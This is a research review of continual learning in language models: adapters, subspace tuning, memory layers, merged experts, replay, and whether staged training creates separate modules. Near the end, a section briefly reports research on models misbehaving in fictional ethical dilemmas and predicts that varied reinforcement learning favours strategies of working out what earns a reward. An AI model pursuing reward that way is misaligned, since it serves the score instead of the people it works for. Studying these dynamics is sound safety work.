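*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) explains why a low-rank change can still cause forgetting. The harm to old inputs depends on the size of the change and how strongly those inputs point along its directions, so even a rank-one change can do great damage if it acts along directions that old inputs use. A high-rank change does no harm if it is orthogonal to those inputs.

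On average, an adapter's rank still affects forgetting. Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026) extended Lee and colleagues' teacher-student model to adapters in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*. Raising the rank past the number of features the new task needed no longer improved transfer, but forgetting kept growing. When they froze the hidden units that the first task used most and let the adapter change only the others, forgetting fell sharply and the network still learned the second task. In this model, explicit separation therefore protected the first task much more than low rank did.

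A penalty can also reduce forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds one based on elastic weight consolidation that uses a sample of older data. At the most protective setting, accuracy on the old domain was 65.9%, compared with 60.9% for the baseline, but stronger penalties made learning slower or weaker.

### Little-used directions

A weight matrix is a sum of simple channels. Each channel picks out one direction of the input, multiplies it by a strength, and writes the result along one direction of the output. The subspace tuning of Chavan and colleagues ranks the channels by strength, protects the top 99%, and replaces every training step ΔW with

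(I − UUᵀ) × ΔW × (I − VVᵀ)

V holds the protected input directions, U holds the protected output directions, and I is the identity matrix. As in Duncker and colleagues' rule for recurrent networks, the two outer factors prevent the change from responding to protected inputs or writing to protected outputs. Unlike that rule, subspace tuning needs no record of activity on the old tasks, because it uses the strong channels of the existing weights as a proxy for what the model has already learned.

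The restriction leaves only 41 channels free in a square matrix with 4,096 rows, so training can change the matrix in 1,681 (41 × 41) independent ways instead of 16.8 million.

The restriction on weight changes also has to apply to the step that the optimiser takes. In a small test on a 0.5-billion-weight model, Chavan and colleagues first restricted only the gradient. Adam, the optimiser, then rescaled each entry of the gradient separately, which put 69% of the final change in protected directions. Restricting the step after Adam had computed it prevented this.

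The table shows results for subspace tuning on the five-pass science training that had damaged the Qwen3 models. Each cell gives accuracy on the new task, then the average score on five tests of older abilities.

| Model size | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Subspace tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 54.1 / 68.4 | 69.5 / 38.0 | 67.1 / 60.4 |
| 4 billion | 67.9 / 78.8 | 73.4 / 42.3 | 80.4 / 75.2 |
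| 8 billion | 60.2 / 81.0 | 76.1 / 47.1 | 85.4 / 80.1 |
| 14 billion | 69.4 / 82.6 | 78.0 / 44.9 | 86.5 / 81.7 |

In models with 8 billion weights or more, subspace tuning lost about one point to forgetting and learned the new task better than ordinary fine-tuning did. The better learning probably means that the ordinary runs were poorly tuned, because unrestricted training can make any change that restricted training can. In a separate run with two passes through the data instead of five, ordinary fine-tuning of the 8-billion-weight model lost 25.5 points rather than 33.9 and learned science slightly better. Chavan and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods may need different learning rates and that they have not fully tuned either one. The true advantage of subspace tuning is therefore likely to be smaller than the table shows.

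One exception was training Qwen2.5 7B on science, where the free 1% was too small to fit the task. With 10% free, the model learned the task but lost 5.7 points on older tests, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning (5.5).

The method can recompute the strong channels during training, which frees new directions. Recomputing them every ten steps raised the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy on medicine from 72.4% to 76.6%, but increased the loss of older abilities from 2.1 to 9.8 points.

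Chavan and colleagues used this version for sequences of tasks. In every two-stage sequence they tried, it preserved more performance on the first task and improved the second more than ordinary fine-tuning did. They also trained a model on finance, then pathology, then science. With ordinary fine-tuning, the finance stage lowered accuracy on pathology by 28 points and on science by 18, and accuracy on finance later fell by 9. With subspace tuning, accuracy on each subject rose during its own stage and stayed near that level.

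This creates implicit modularity between the original model and what it learns later. Every input passes through all the weights, with no selection of parts at run time, and the new changes affect an input only to the extent that it points along the free directions. A new task can still use everything the model knew, so it loses little transfer, but it cannot improve the protected channels. The rule does not separate new tasks from one another, because they all use the weak channels. Recomputing which channels are protected may help, because any channels a new task has strengthened then become protected.

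### Memories that change a few slots at a time

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a table of a million slots, each with a key and a value. For every token, the layer does four lookups, finds the 32 best-matching keys in each, and adds up their values, weighted by how well each key matches. The slots are tiny, explicit modules that the lookup selects automatically.

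This alone did not prevent forgetting. Some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, and training every slot that a new fact touched damaged them. Lin and colleagues therefore gave each slot a score:

score = share of the current lookups × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and n is how many of those batches use the slot. With N = 1,000, a slot that every batch uses scores zero, however active it is now, while a slot that nine batches use has its share multiplied by 4.6. Training updates only the 500 highest-scoring slots. The counts provide a record of which slots earlier knowledge relies on, which ordinary training lacks.

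A model with a memory layer learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time. Its score on a different set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% with LoRA and 89% with ordinary fine-tuning of a model without a memory layer. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added similar memory layers to an existing model with 0.5 billion weights and also reported minimal forgetting.

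Both studies taught models facts, but Lin and colleagues concede that a model could look facts up in documents instead. Learning one isolated fact also does little to help a model learn another, so these tests would not reveal whether separate parts reduce this kind of transfer. A skill such as programming may not fit into a few hundred slots.

Wu tested a related design on a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion ordinary weights and a memory table of 51 billion weights. The last two or three tokens determine which rows of the table the model uses. Wu taught the model to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, using three methods.

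| What training changed | Change in loss on code | Average rise in loss on earlier languages |
|---|---|---|
| Memory rows only | −0.002 | 0.305 |
| One adapter throughout | +0.080 | 0.300 |
| A new adapter per language, then merged | +0.025 | 0.157 |

The memory protected the original model best, but it did not stop later languages from interfering with earlier ones, and it learned difficult languages less well. Each language used between 51,000 and 150,000 rows of the memory and shared fewer than 5,000 with earlier languages, so a small overlap did a lot of harm. The shared rows may correspond to wording that appears in every prompt. The results come from a single run of each method, and the adapters had far more trainable weights than the memory.

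Wu argues that developers should put new knowledge only in the memory table, because damage to the original model would build up over years of updates, while conflicts inside the table are a memory-management problem. But if the table loses old entries as fast as a shared adapter does, forgetting still happens in the table instead of the original model.

### Experts trained apart

Developers can also train whole sections of a network separately. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) started from a 7-billion-weight model trained on public text. For each private dataset, they copied the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own, and trained the copy as an "expert" alongside the frozen original. They also kept the shared attention layers frozen so that every expert learned to work with the same layers around it. A router then chose several experts for each token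 in each layer.

On a range of tests, the public model averaged 36.9. A model trained further on code alone fell to 27.5, because it lost more elsewhere than it gained on code. The combined model, with experts for code, mathematics and educational text, reached 47.8. A comparable model trained on all the data together reached 51.5 with twice the computation, but only 46.3 with equal computation and half the data. The combined model fell furthest behind the jointly trained one on code, where it scored 17.3 against 27.0. In a larger version, the news expert was specialised, since removing it made the model worse at writing news but barely affected other tasks.

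*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to the later training stages, where freezing the shared layers failed. A tool-use expert scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen and 46.4 when training also updated the layers that read and write tokens, which had to change to handle new symbols. Morrison and colleagues therefore trained each expert with some shared layers unfrozen, averaged the resulting layers, and trained a router on 5% of the fine-tuning data. The table compares this approach with three ways of training a single dense model, in which every token uses all the weights.

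| Training | All tests | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 51.3 |
| In sequence, no mid-training | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 93.1 |
| Together, no mid-training | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 92.8 |
| Separate experts, with mid-training | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |
| Together, with mid-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 90.4 |

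The fairest comparisons are between rows with the same training stages. Without mid-training, the model that learned the domains in sequence scored 2.5 points lower than the one that learned them together. With mid-training, the model that combined separate experts scored 1.4 points lower than the dense model that learned the domains together, even though it had five sets of feed-forward layers and the dense model had one. Separation seems to have avoided some forgetting, but it lost almost ten points on code, probably because the code expert could not benefit from the other domains' data.

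The modules did not fully protect the model's earlier abilities either. The model's chat score fell by ten points, even though one expert was a frozen copy of the original layers. The experts also depended on replay. When the mathematics expert trained only on mathematical examples during fine-tuning, its average over all tests was 25.8, compared with 36.8 when the training also included general examples.

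The experts also divided the work only weakly at run time. The model scored 56.2 on mathematics with all five experts active, but 12.2 with only the router's first choice active. If one expert did the mathematics, the score should not have fallen that much. Still, replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed every other score by less than two, so developers can at least update the parts independently.

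### Replay in one dense model

Marek and colleagues argue that a network doesn't need separate parts to avoid forgetting if its training includes a signal about old data and it has spare capacity. For that signal, they apply a KL penalty to old text. If the old text is unavailable, the model can generate a substitute. When they gave a 1-billion-weight Llama model only the marker that begins a text, it produced passages resembling its pretraining data. With these passages replayed during training, the model learned Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, with almost no loss on tests of science and general knowledge.

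The penalty matters as much as the replayed text. Ordinary next-token training on another model's pretraining data caused more forgetting than no replay at all, probably because it taught the model a new kind of text. The penalty only preserves the model's old predictions, and it worked equally well on that data and on text the model wrote itself.

Replay can even help with the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls replay the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. It cites work by Kotha and Liang in which replaying general text made training on a new subject up to 2.06 times as data-efficient. Separate modules tend to lose this kind of benefit.

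Replay fails when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model of 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens. After that, the model could get better at Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with replay. Small commercial models can have even more training text per weight, so this limit may matter in practice. A model at this limit needs more weights, but adding a module is only one way to provide them.

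Lin and colleagues object that replay becomes unwieldy as a model learns more, because the model has to rehearse more material from more stages. Marek and colleagues' results do not rule this out, because their models were small and mostly learned only one new task.

### What developers choose

Some developers train specialist models separately, partly to avoid interference. According to the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning on several domains at once has to reconcile competing updates, while training on them in turn makes the result depend on the order. The model's developers trained four specialists from the same base model, for code, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. They then combined the specialists' abilities in one model by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer, the specialist for that subject computes its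 own probabilities for each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

Other developers have done the same with twelve specialists (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026), seven (*Motif 3*, 2026) and two (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) lists DeepSeek and NVIDIA among the companies that use this approach for frontier models.

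Distilling specialists into one student is the strongest evidence against the argument that designers select for modular models. Interference has favoured a modular training *procedure*, in which a label on each prompt determines which specialist teaches the student, but the finished student is one model that shares its weights across subjects. Distillation can still erode what the student already knew. To counter this, NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with an earlier version of the student as the teacher for subjects that no specialist covers, which is close to replay.

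Some released models have separate parts, but mostly for reasons other than reducing forgetting. Morrison and colleagues note that developers usually adopt mixtures of experts to save computation. Wu reports that the memory in Qwen3.8 has fixed addresses partly so that the table can be stored away from the main processors with little overhead. Shi and colleagues used separate parts so that organisations could contribute private data without sharing it, and withdraw it later.

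The cost of updates supports the argument better. If training on a new domain damages the old ones, a developer may have to retrain on everything each time. Adding five domains of equal size one by one would then take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 rounds of training on a domain, compared with five rounds for separate experts. Forgetting creates this extra cost, so a developer who chooses experts to save money is still responding indirectly to forgetting. Replay and subspace tuning could avoid much of this cost in a single dense model, but this is untested over long sequences of updates to the largest models.

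## Do training stages by themselves create separate parts in a language model?

Adapters, memory tables and experts are separate because developers built them that way. A dense model might also divide without anyone planning it, with knowledge from pretraining in one part and skills from reinforcement learning in another. There is little evidence of this so far. Frontier models are trained under few of the conditions that produced modules in small networks, and reinforcement learning changes weights in nearly every layer. But most of the available measurements could not have detected modules, so this remains possible.

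### Conditions that produced modules in small networks

| Condition | Effect in small networks | In frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks return and still count | rewarded networks for remembering, but rarely produced modules alone | partly present |
| Connection cost | made evolved networks more modular | weak, and mostly confined to pretraining |
| Scarce capacity | increased modularity or specialisation in some networks | unknown for the largest models |
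| Gate on learning | kept training on one task away from another task's neurons | weak in dense models, built into mixtures of experts |
| Low-dimensional inputs | led to explicit modules | unknown |

Old tasks return in later training stages because the stages are not fully distinct. Lambert (2026) notes in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that mid-training now includes written-out reasoning and overlaps strongly with supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1's training began with fine-tuning on reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on a selection of the model's own answers, and more reinforcement learning. A single reinforcement learning run can now cover about a million environments, which are tasks with a way to score the model's attempts.

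However, ordinary pretraining text returns only if developers replay it. When tasks do return, training favours weights that handle all of them, as it did in the linear unit that alternated between two tasks. If modules formed during a single run on the million environments, interference between tasks learned together would be a more likely cause than forgetting.

Developers compare very few candidate models, so their choices select only weakly for models that retain what they learned earlier. Ellefsen and colleagues went through about eight million networks in each evolutionary run, and selecting for retention still did not produce modules unless networks were also penalized for their connections.

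Weight decay is the nearest thing to a connection cost in language models. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, usually by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a constant such as 0.1. With an average learning rate of 0.0001, half a million steps of pretraining would shrink a weight to less than 1% of its size if training on the data did not push it back up. With a learning rate of one millionth, a thousand steps of reinforcement learning would shrink it by 0.01%. Any structure that weight decay promotes should therefore form mainly in pretraining, before later stages can overwrite anything. Weight decay also does not depend on the length of a connection. In the 2019 experiments with 20 tasks, a similar penalty had little effect on the number of clusters.

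It is unclear how close the largest models come to running out of capacity. Marek and colleagues' model of 6 million weights did run out, but a shortage of capacity does not necessarily create separate parts. In Wu and Gu's experiments, Q rose with the number of tasks only in networks that were struggling to learn them, but a network with no spare capacity may have to reuse the same weights for everything.

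A dense model has no dedicated gate on learning, but it could learn something similar, as Flesch and colleagues' networks did when the task cue kept changing. A prompt can serve as a cue, and it changes constantly when training covers many environments, so gates could form that separate the environments within a stage. The stages themselves come one after another, like tasks learned in blocks, and the networks that Flesch and colleagues trained that way developed no task-specific neurons.

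Johnston and Fusi's results are hard to apply to language models because their networks had one hidden layer, while a language model has dozens, each taking its input from the one before. That input could be low-dimensional in some layers and high-dimensional in others. Where it is high-dimensional and there are many tasks, their results suggest that the tasks would use separate directions rather than separate neurons.

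### Small changes in nearly every layer

If reinforcement learning built a part of its own, the weights it changed might be concentrated somewhere. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models with the versions they started from. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. (They counted methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers, such as DPO, as reinforcement learning.)

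In the two models they examined most closely, the changed weights were scattered at similar rates through nearly every matrix in every layer, although they called these weights a "subnetwork", which suggests a distinct part. The only clear exception was layer normalisation, which rescales signals and hardly changed. The changes also had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, so they did not lie in a small subspace like those of a low-rank adapter. But rank counts every direction equally, however slight the change along it. Tiny changes at random positions would also have nearly full rank, so the high rank is little evidence of where the important changes were.

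Mukherjee and colleagues then went back to the starting model, froze every weight outside the subnetwork, and repeated the training. The new model scored slightly higher than the one trained without freezing, averaging 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for a method called PRIME. More than 90% of the weights in the two models matched. The frozen weights evidently did not need to change. But the weights in the subnetwork do not necessarily form a part with its own function, because every input still passes through the frozen weights too.

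Two tasks can interfere even if training on them changes entirely different weights. Suppose training on task A changes only the first of a unit's two weights, leaving them at (1, 0). Task A uses the input (1, 1), so the output is 1. Training on task B then changes only the second weight, from 0 to 0.5, which raises the output on task A to 1.5. Separate weights protect a task only if the weights changed for the other task don't affect its output.

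### Rounding makes the changes look sparser

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding when computers store weights. Many developers use a format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight is lost to rounding. Training still produces nonzero gradients for nearly all the weights, and a more precise copy of the weights accumulates the small changes.

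A stored weight of 0.02 changes only once its updates add up to about 0.00008. With a learning rate of one millionth, the Adam optimiser moves a weight by about a millionth per step, so the stored weight would change after around 80 steps in the same direction. Cheng and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times as high for supervised fine-tuning, at which two steps would be enough. The learning rate is the main control on how sparse the updates are, so part of the difference in sparsity between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning may come from the different learning rates that developers choose.

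This undermines Mukherjee and colleagues' claim that training left about 70% of the weights in the PRIME model unchanged. They seem to have inferred this from stored weights, which cannot show changes too small to survive rounding. Their test for change was also rather crude, because it treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Neighbouring BF16 values near 0.001 are closer together than that, so the test missed some real changes to small weights.

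*The Path Not Taken* (2025) repeated the comparison with a test designed for BF16. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning typically left 0.6% to 18.8%. The figures for recent models are lower than those Mukherjee and colleagues reported, but the gap between the two kinds of training remains. The model uses the BF16-rounded weights to produce its answers, so a weight that looks unchanged works as it did before.

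Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on answers that the model was already likely to give. When they fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, 91.2% of its weights stayed the same, although this was supervised training. Two models trained by DPO on less familiar answers kept only about 7% or 8% of their weights unchanged. A KL penalty made almost no difference (69.8% unchanged with it and 68.8% without). Some of these comparisons used released models whose training differed in other ways, so differences in learning rate may explain part of the pattern. On either explanation, the number of unchanged weights measures how gently training changed the model, and a gentle change can preserve old abilities without putting the new ones in a separate part of the model.

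### Overlap has to be compared with chance

If two training stages each changed a random 20% of a model's weights, on average 4% of the weights would change in both (20% of 20%). Only an overlap clearly below 4% would suggest that training keeps the two stages apart.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured the overlap between pairs of training runs and reported the overlap expected by chance for each pair. The table shows their results converted to percentages of all the model's weights.

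| What differed between the two runs | Changed in each run | Changed in both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 36.7 and 36.7 | 22.2 | 13.5 |
| Training data | 36.7 and 14.6 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9 and 23.0 | 7.6 | 3.0 |

The most relevant comparison is between two datasets, one of people's and models' preferences between answers to general requests, and the other of attempts at mathematics problems. If training had given the two subjects separate weights, fewer than 5.4% of the weights should have changed in both runs, but almost twice that many did.

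This counts against separation at the level of individual weights, but it doesn't show that the shared weights do anything in common, because rounding could produce the same overlap. A small weight needs only a small update before its stored value changes, so the same small weights may change visibly in every run. Suppose half of a model's weights are small and each has a 40% chance of changing visibly, while the other half never do. Each run then visibly changes 20% of all the weights, and two independent runs share 8%, double the 4% expected if all weights were equally likely to change.

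A fairer baseline would use weights of similar size from the same matrix. The runs also each started from the same model, whereas real training stages follow one another. Training on mathematics after training on preferences might change different weights than training on mathematics alone.

### Attention heads before and after training

Attention heads are a more natural place to look for parts than individual weights. Each head selects information from earlier in the text and passes it on, and researchers can switch heads off or replace their activity to see what depends on them. A set of components that a model relies on for some behaviour is called a circuit.

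Rojas Nunez and colleagues looked for a circuit in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after training on science questions. They gave the model pairs of chemistry questions that differed in one respect, such as the molecule or the order of the answer options. They then replaced the activity of some heads during one question with their activity during the other, and searched for a small set of heads that would switch the model to the other question's answer. The search minimised

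−log P(the other question's answer) + λ × Σ mₕ

where mₕ is near 1 if the activity of head h is replaced and near 0 if it is not, and λ sets the penalty for using more heads.

The original model's circuit had 297 of the 576 attention heads. After supervised fine-tuning, the circuit had 265 heads and included 52% of the heads in the original circuit. After reinforcement learning, it had 296 heads and included 68% of them. Rojas Nunez and colleagues base their explanation of forgetting on this difference.

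But two circuits that each contain about half of the model's heads will overlap heavily by chance. A random set of 265 heads would include 46% of the original circuit on average, and a random set of 296 would include 51%. The overlap therefore exceeded chance by about 6 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 17 after reinforcement learning. The difference between the methods remains, but the circuit after supervised fine-tuning looks barely related to the original.

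This could mean that fine-tuning rebuilt the circuit almost completely, or that the search gives unstable results. Running the search twice on the unchanged model with different random seeds would be a useful check. If the two searches agreed on only 70% of the heads, then 68% after reinforcement learning would be about what we would expect from a perfectly preserved circuit. The circuits found during training are another possible sign of an unstable search. In runs that reached high scores on the new task, reinforcement learning kept 69.8% of the original heads after one pass through the data and 72.5% after two. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that continued training restored parts of the circuit, but a noisy search could also produce a rise of that size.

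They also used only chemistry questions to find the circuit, and these are close to the task the model was learning. The abilities they tested for forgetting included common sense, factual accuracy and following instructions, and the heads behind those could have changed more or less than the chemistry circuit. To connect circuits with forgetting, researchers would need to map the circuits for the abilities the model lost.

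One further result looks like a part forming. After supervised fine-tuning, each head in a tight cluster became unusually important to the new task. Disrupting any one of them did a lot of harm, and keeping only that one recovered much of the behaviour. Reinforcement learning spread the work more evenly across heads, much as in the original model. Supervised fine-tuning therefore concentrated the new task in fewer heads and also caused more forgetting. If those heads formed a protective module, they formed too late to protect the old abilities, or they displaced heads that the old abilities needed. Testing whether silencing the cluster harmed only science questions would help to show whether it was a module at all.

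*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Laitinen Imanov, 2026) gives a much more detailed account of where overwriting happens. It reports that sequential training severely disrupted 15% to 23% of attention heads, mainly in lower layers, and that freezing the attention weights reduced forgetting by 64%. These figures deserve no weight without better documentation. Three of the six models were GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Laitinen Imanov reports fine-tuning through their companies' interfaces while recording gradients and internal activity, neither of which those interfaces normally provide. The paper also contradicts itself. It reports the most forgetting for the least similar tasks, but also that greater similarity went with more forgetting. The largest model had 1.5 trillion weights according to the abstract,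 but 400 billion according to the discussion.

### A record of training order

A language model can retain a trace of its training stages even if no stage has a separate part of the model. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model in six stages, with five passes through each stage's data. They then tested the model on material from every stage and averaged its internal activity for each one. In a two-dimensional view, the six averages lay along a straight line in the order of training.

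The direction of the line is the average for the first stage minus the average for the last, combined over several runs. Choosing it this way tends to separate those two stages, but it does not put the four stages between them in the right order, out of 24 possible orders. The direction also worked in independent fine-tuning runs. Even the difference between the fifth and sixth stages was enough to put the four earlier ones in order, so it may be possible to recover the order of a model's pretraining data by fine-tuning the model and looking at its activity.

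All six stages share the same direction and differ only in their position along it. Someone who reads the activity can use that position to tell roughly when the model learned something, which looks like a form of separation. In implicit modules, however, each stage would have directions of its own. If the six averages lay at equal distances from a common centre, along six directions at right angles to each other, they would all be equally far apart. If they were evenly spaced along a line, the first would be five times as far from the last as from the second.

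The two-dimensional view could hide further separation in other directions, but the line is better understood as showing how recently the model was trained on each stage's material than as a set of separate parts. It does not protect the earlier material from being forgotten. The stages in the experiment also required the same kind of work, unlike pretraining and reinforcement learning.

*Fresh in memory* reports that models can directly access information about training order. In principle, this information could help keep the stages separate by acting as a cue for a gate, like the task cues in Flesch and colleagues' networks. Training would still have to reward the model for using it that way.

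### Narrow and broad changes in behaviour

Developers train models to be helpful, honest and safe, partly by teaching them a consistent character. If each training stage created its own part of the model, this character might appear only in situations like those used to teach it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar pattern at Anthropic, where alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and efforts to shape the character of the company's model, Claude, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

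Other training generalizes much further. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved results on that test but not on separate audits.

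The contrast shows that the content of the training matters, since these were all ways of improving the same kind of behaviour. A change to weights shared across contexts can have narrow effects as well as broad ones, so narrow results need not come from a module that is active only in certain contexts. Suppose a model refuses a request when a score reaches 0.5, and training raises the score by 0.3 in every context. If the score rises from 0.3 to 0.6 in formal conversations and from 0.1 to 0.4 in fiction, the model will now refuse only in formal conversations.

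A broad change can also come from a small, separate part. If a few neurons detected dishonesty and the whole model relied on them, changing those neurons would affect the model in every context. They would be a module for a function rather than for a training stage. Researchers therefore need to look inside the model, and even Anthropic's understanding of what is there is incomplete. Lindsey writes that the interpretability team used to aim mainly to break models down into understandable components and describe how they interact, but over the past year has moved towards work that can help with safety sooner.

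Later training may also favour strategies that many tasks share. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduced a way to measure why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, such as trying to work out what earns a reward and doing it, whatever the task.

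A simplified calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a developer spreads 100,000 attempts evenly across ten environments. Training can then reinforce a strategy that works in only one environment up to 10,000 times, and a strategy that works in all of them up to 100,000 times. With 10,000 environments, it can reinforce the specialised strategy at most ten times, but the general one still up to 100,000 times. Frontier models are trained on more attempts, but the number of attempts per environment may be similar. Lambert reports that one recent model, Beam, made more than 100 million attempts during reinforcement learning. Spread evenly over a million environments, that would be about a hundred attempts in each.

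*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about problem-solving strategies. It describes reinforcement learning with equations like those biologists use for competing species, in which a strategy's share grows if its advantage is above a certain level and shrinks if it is below. Even a correct strategy can lose share if it is difficult and applies to only one field, while a widely useful one, such as brute computation, takes over.

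Whether this happens depends on how well the model distinguishes between types of problem. Suppose a tenth of the training problems are about geometry. A geometric trick solves all of those and nothing else, while brute computation solves 80% of every type of problem. If the choice of strategy didn't depend on the problem, the trick would succeed 10% of the time and computation 80%, so the model would lose the trick. If the choice were made separately for geometry problems, the model would keep the trick, because it solves all of them and computation solves only 80%. A model that already has something like a gate, which selects a strategy by problem type, can therefore keep its specialised strategies. A model without one tends to lose them before a gate has time to form.

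This pressure works against a separate part for each task or stage, but not against all modules. A strategy that many tasks share could still have its own part, like the clusters in the 2019 networks that carried out steps common to several tasks. Some writers use "module" for the steps themselves rather than for a part of the network. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses it for skills, and ways of passing information between them, that together generate a line of reasoning. The paper argues that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning succeed in combination because models learn to recombine these modules. A model could do this while using the same weights for every skill.

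### Training the same model in stages and all at once

A controlled experiment could separate the effect of training in stages from the effect of the data used in each stage. Researchers would train several copies of one small pretrained model on the same examples of, for example, chat, mathematics and code. Some copies would learn the three subjects one after another, and others would learn them mixed together. The total number of steps and the learning rates would have to match, and the weights would need to be stored precisely enough that rounding did not hide small changes. Each version would need several random seeds, and the staged versions would need different orders to distinguish the effect of a subject's position from the effect of the subject itself.

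The researchers would then remove components one at a time to find which ones each subject relied on. If the subjects shared fewer components in the staged models than in the mixed ones, and fewer than expected by chance, the stages would have made them more separate. If the subjects were equally separate in both kinds of model, the differences between the subjects would be enough to explain the separation.

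Small sets of heads can fail to overlap by chance. In a model with 576 heads, like the one Rojas Nunez and colleagues studied, two random sets of 29 heads share about 1.5 on average, and roughly one pair in five shares none. Finding no overlap between one pair of such sets would be weak evidence of separation. Larger sets give a more reliable comparison, but they may include heads that hardly matter. The researchers should also repeat the search on the same model, because if two searches for the same subject found different heads, the results would reveal little about the overlap between two subjects.

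Removing whole sets of components would be more informative than counting the components that mathematics and code share. Suppose silencing the mathematics heads lowers mathematics scores by 20 points in both kinds of model, but lowers code scores by 12 points in the mixed models and only 4 in the staged ones. The staged models would then be more divided, even if the number of shared heads was the same. Detecting implicit modules would require a similar test on directions of activity. The researchers could remove the directions that mathematics uses most, measure the damage to code, and compare it with the damage from removing random directions that carry equally strong activity.

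Researchers cannot locate the part of a model responsible for an ability it has forgotten. If the staged models had lost most of their chat ability, the heads that still affected chat might be few and unrepresentative, which would make the models look more divided than they were. Researchers could address this by choosing subjects and learning rates that cause only moderate forgetting, or by comparing staged and mixed models at a point where they perform equally well on every subject.

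Even if the staged models were more separated, the cause would still be uncertain. Besides changing the amount of forgetting, learning one subject at a time removes interference between subjects within a batch and lets the first subject shape the features that later ones build on. Researchers could train further copies in stages with varying amounts of replay, which would restore the missing training signal about old subjects. If a little replay made the model more divided than no replay did, that would fit the idea that a network separates its tasks when training penalises it for forgetting. If replay simply made the staged models resemble the mixed ones, that would suggest that the order of the data, rather than pressure to remember, had caused the separation.

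Reinforcement learning would be harder to include because the model generates its own training examples. Two copies that start to differ will soon be learning from different answers, even if they are given the same problems. The cleanest version of the experiment would begin with supervised training alone. Researchers could then add reinforcement learning, with the same problems and the same number of attempts in each arm, and record the answers. They could train fresh copies on those answers, in the original order or shuffled, to measure how much of any difference came from the order and how much from what the model had written.
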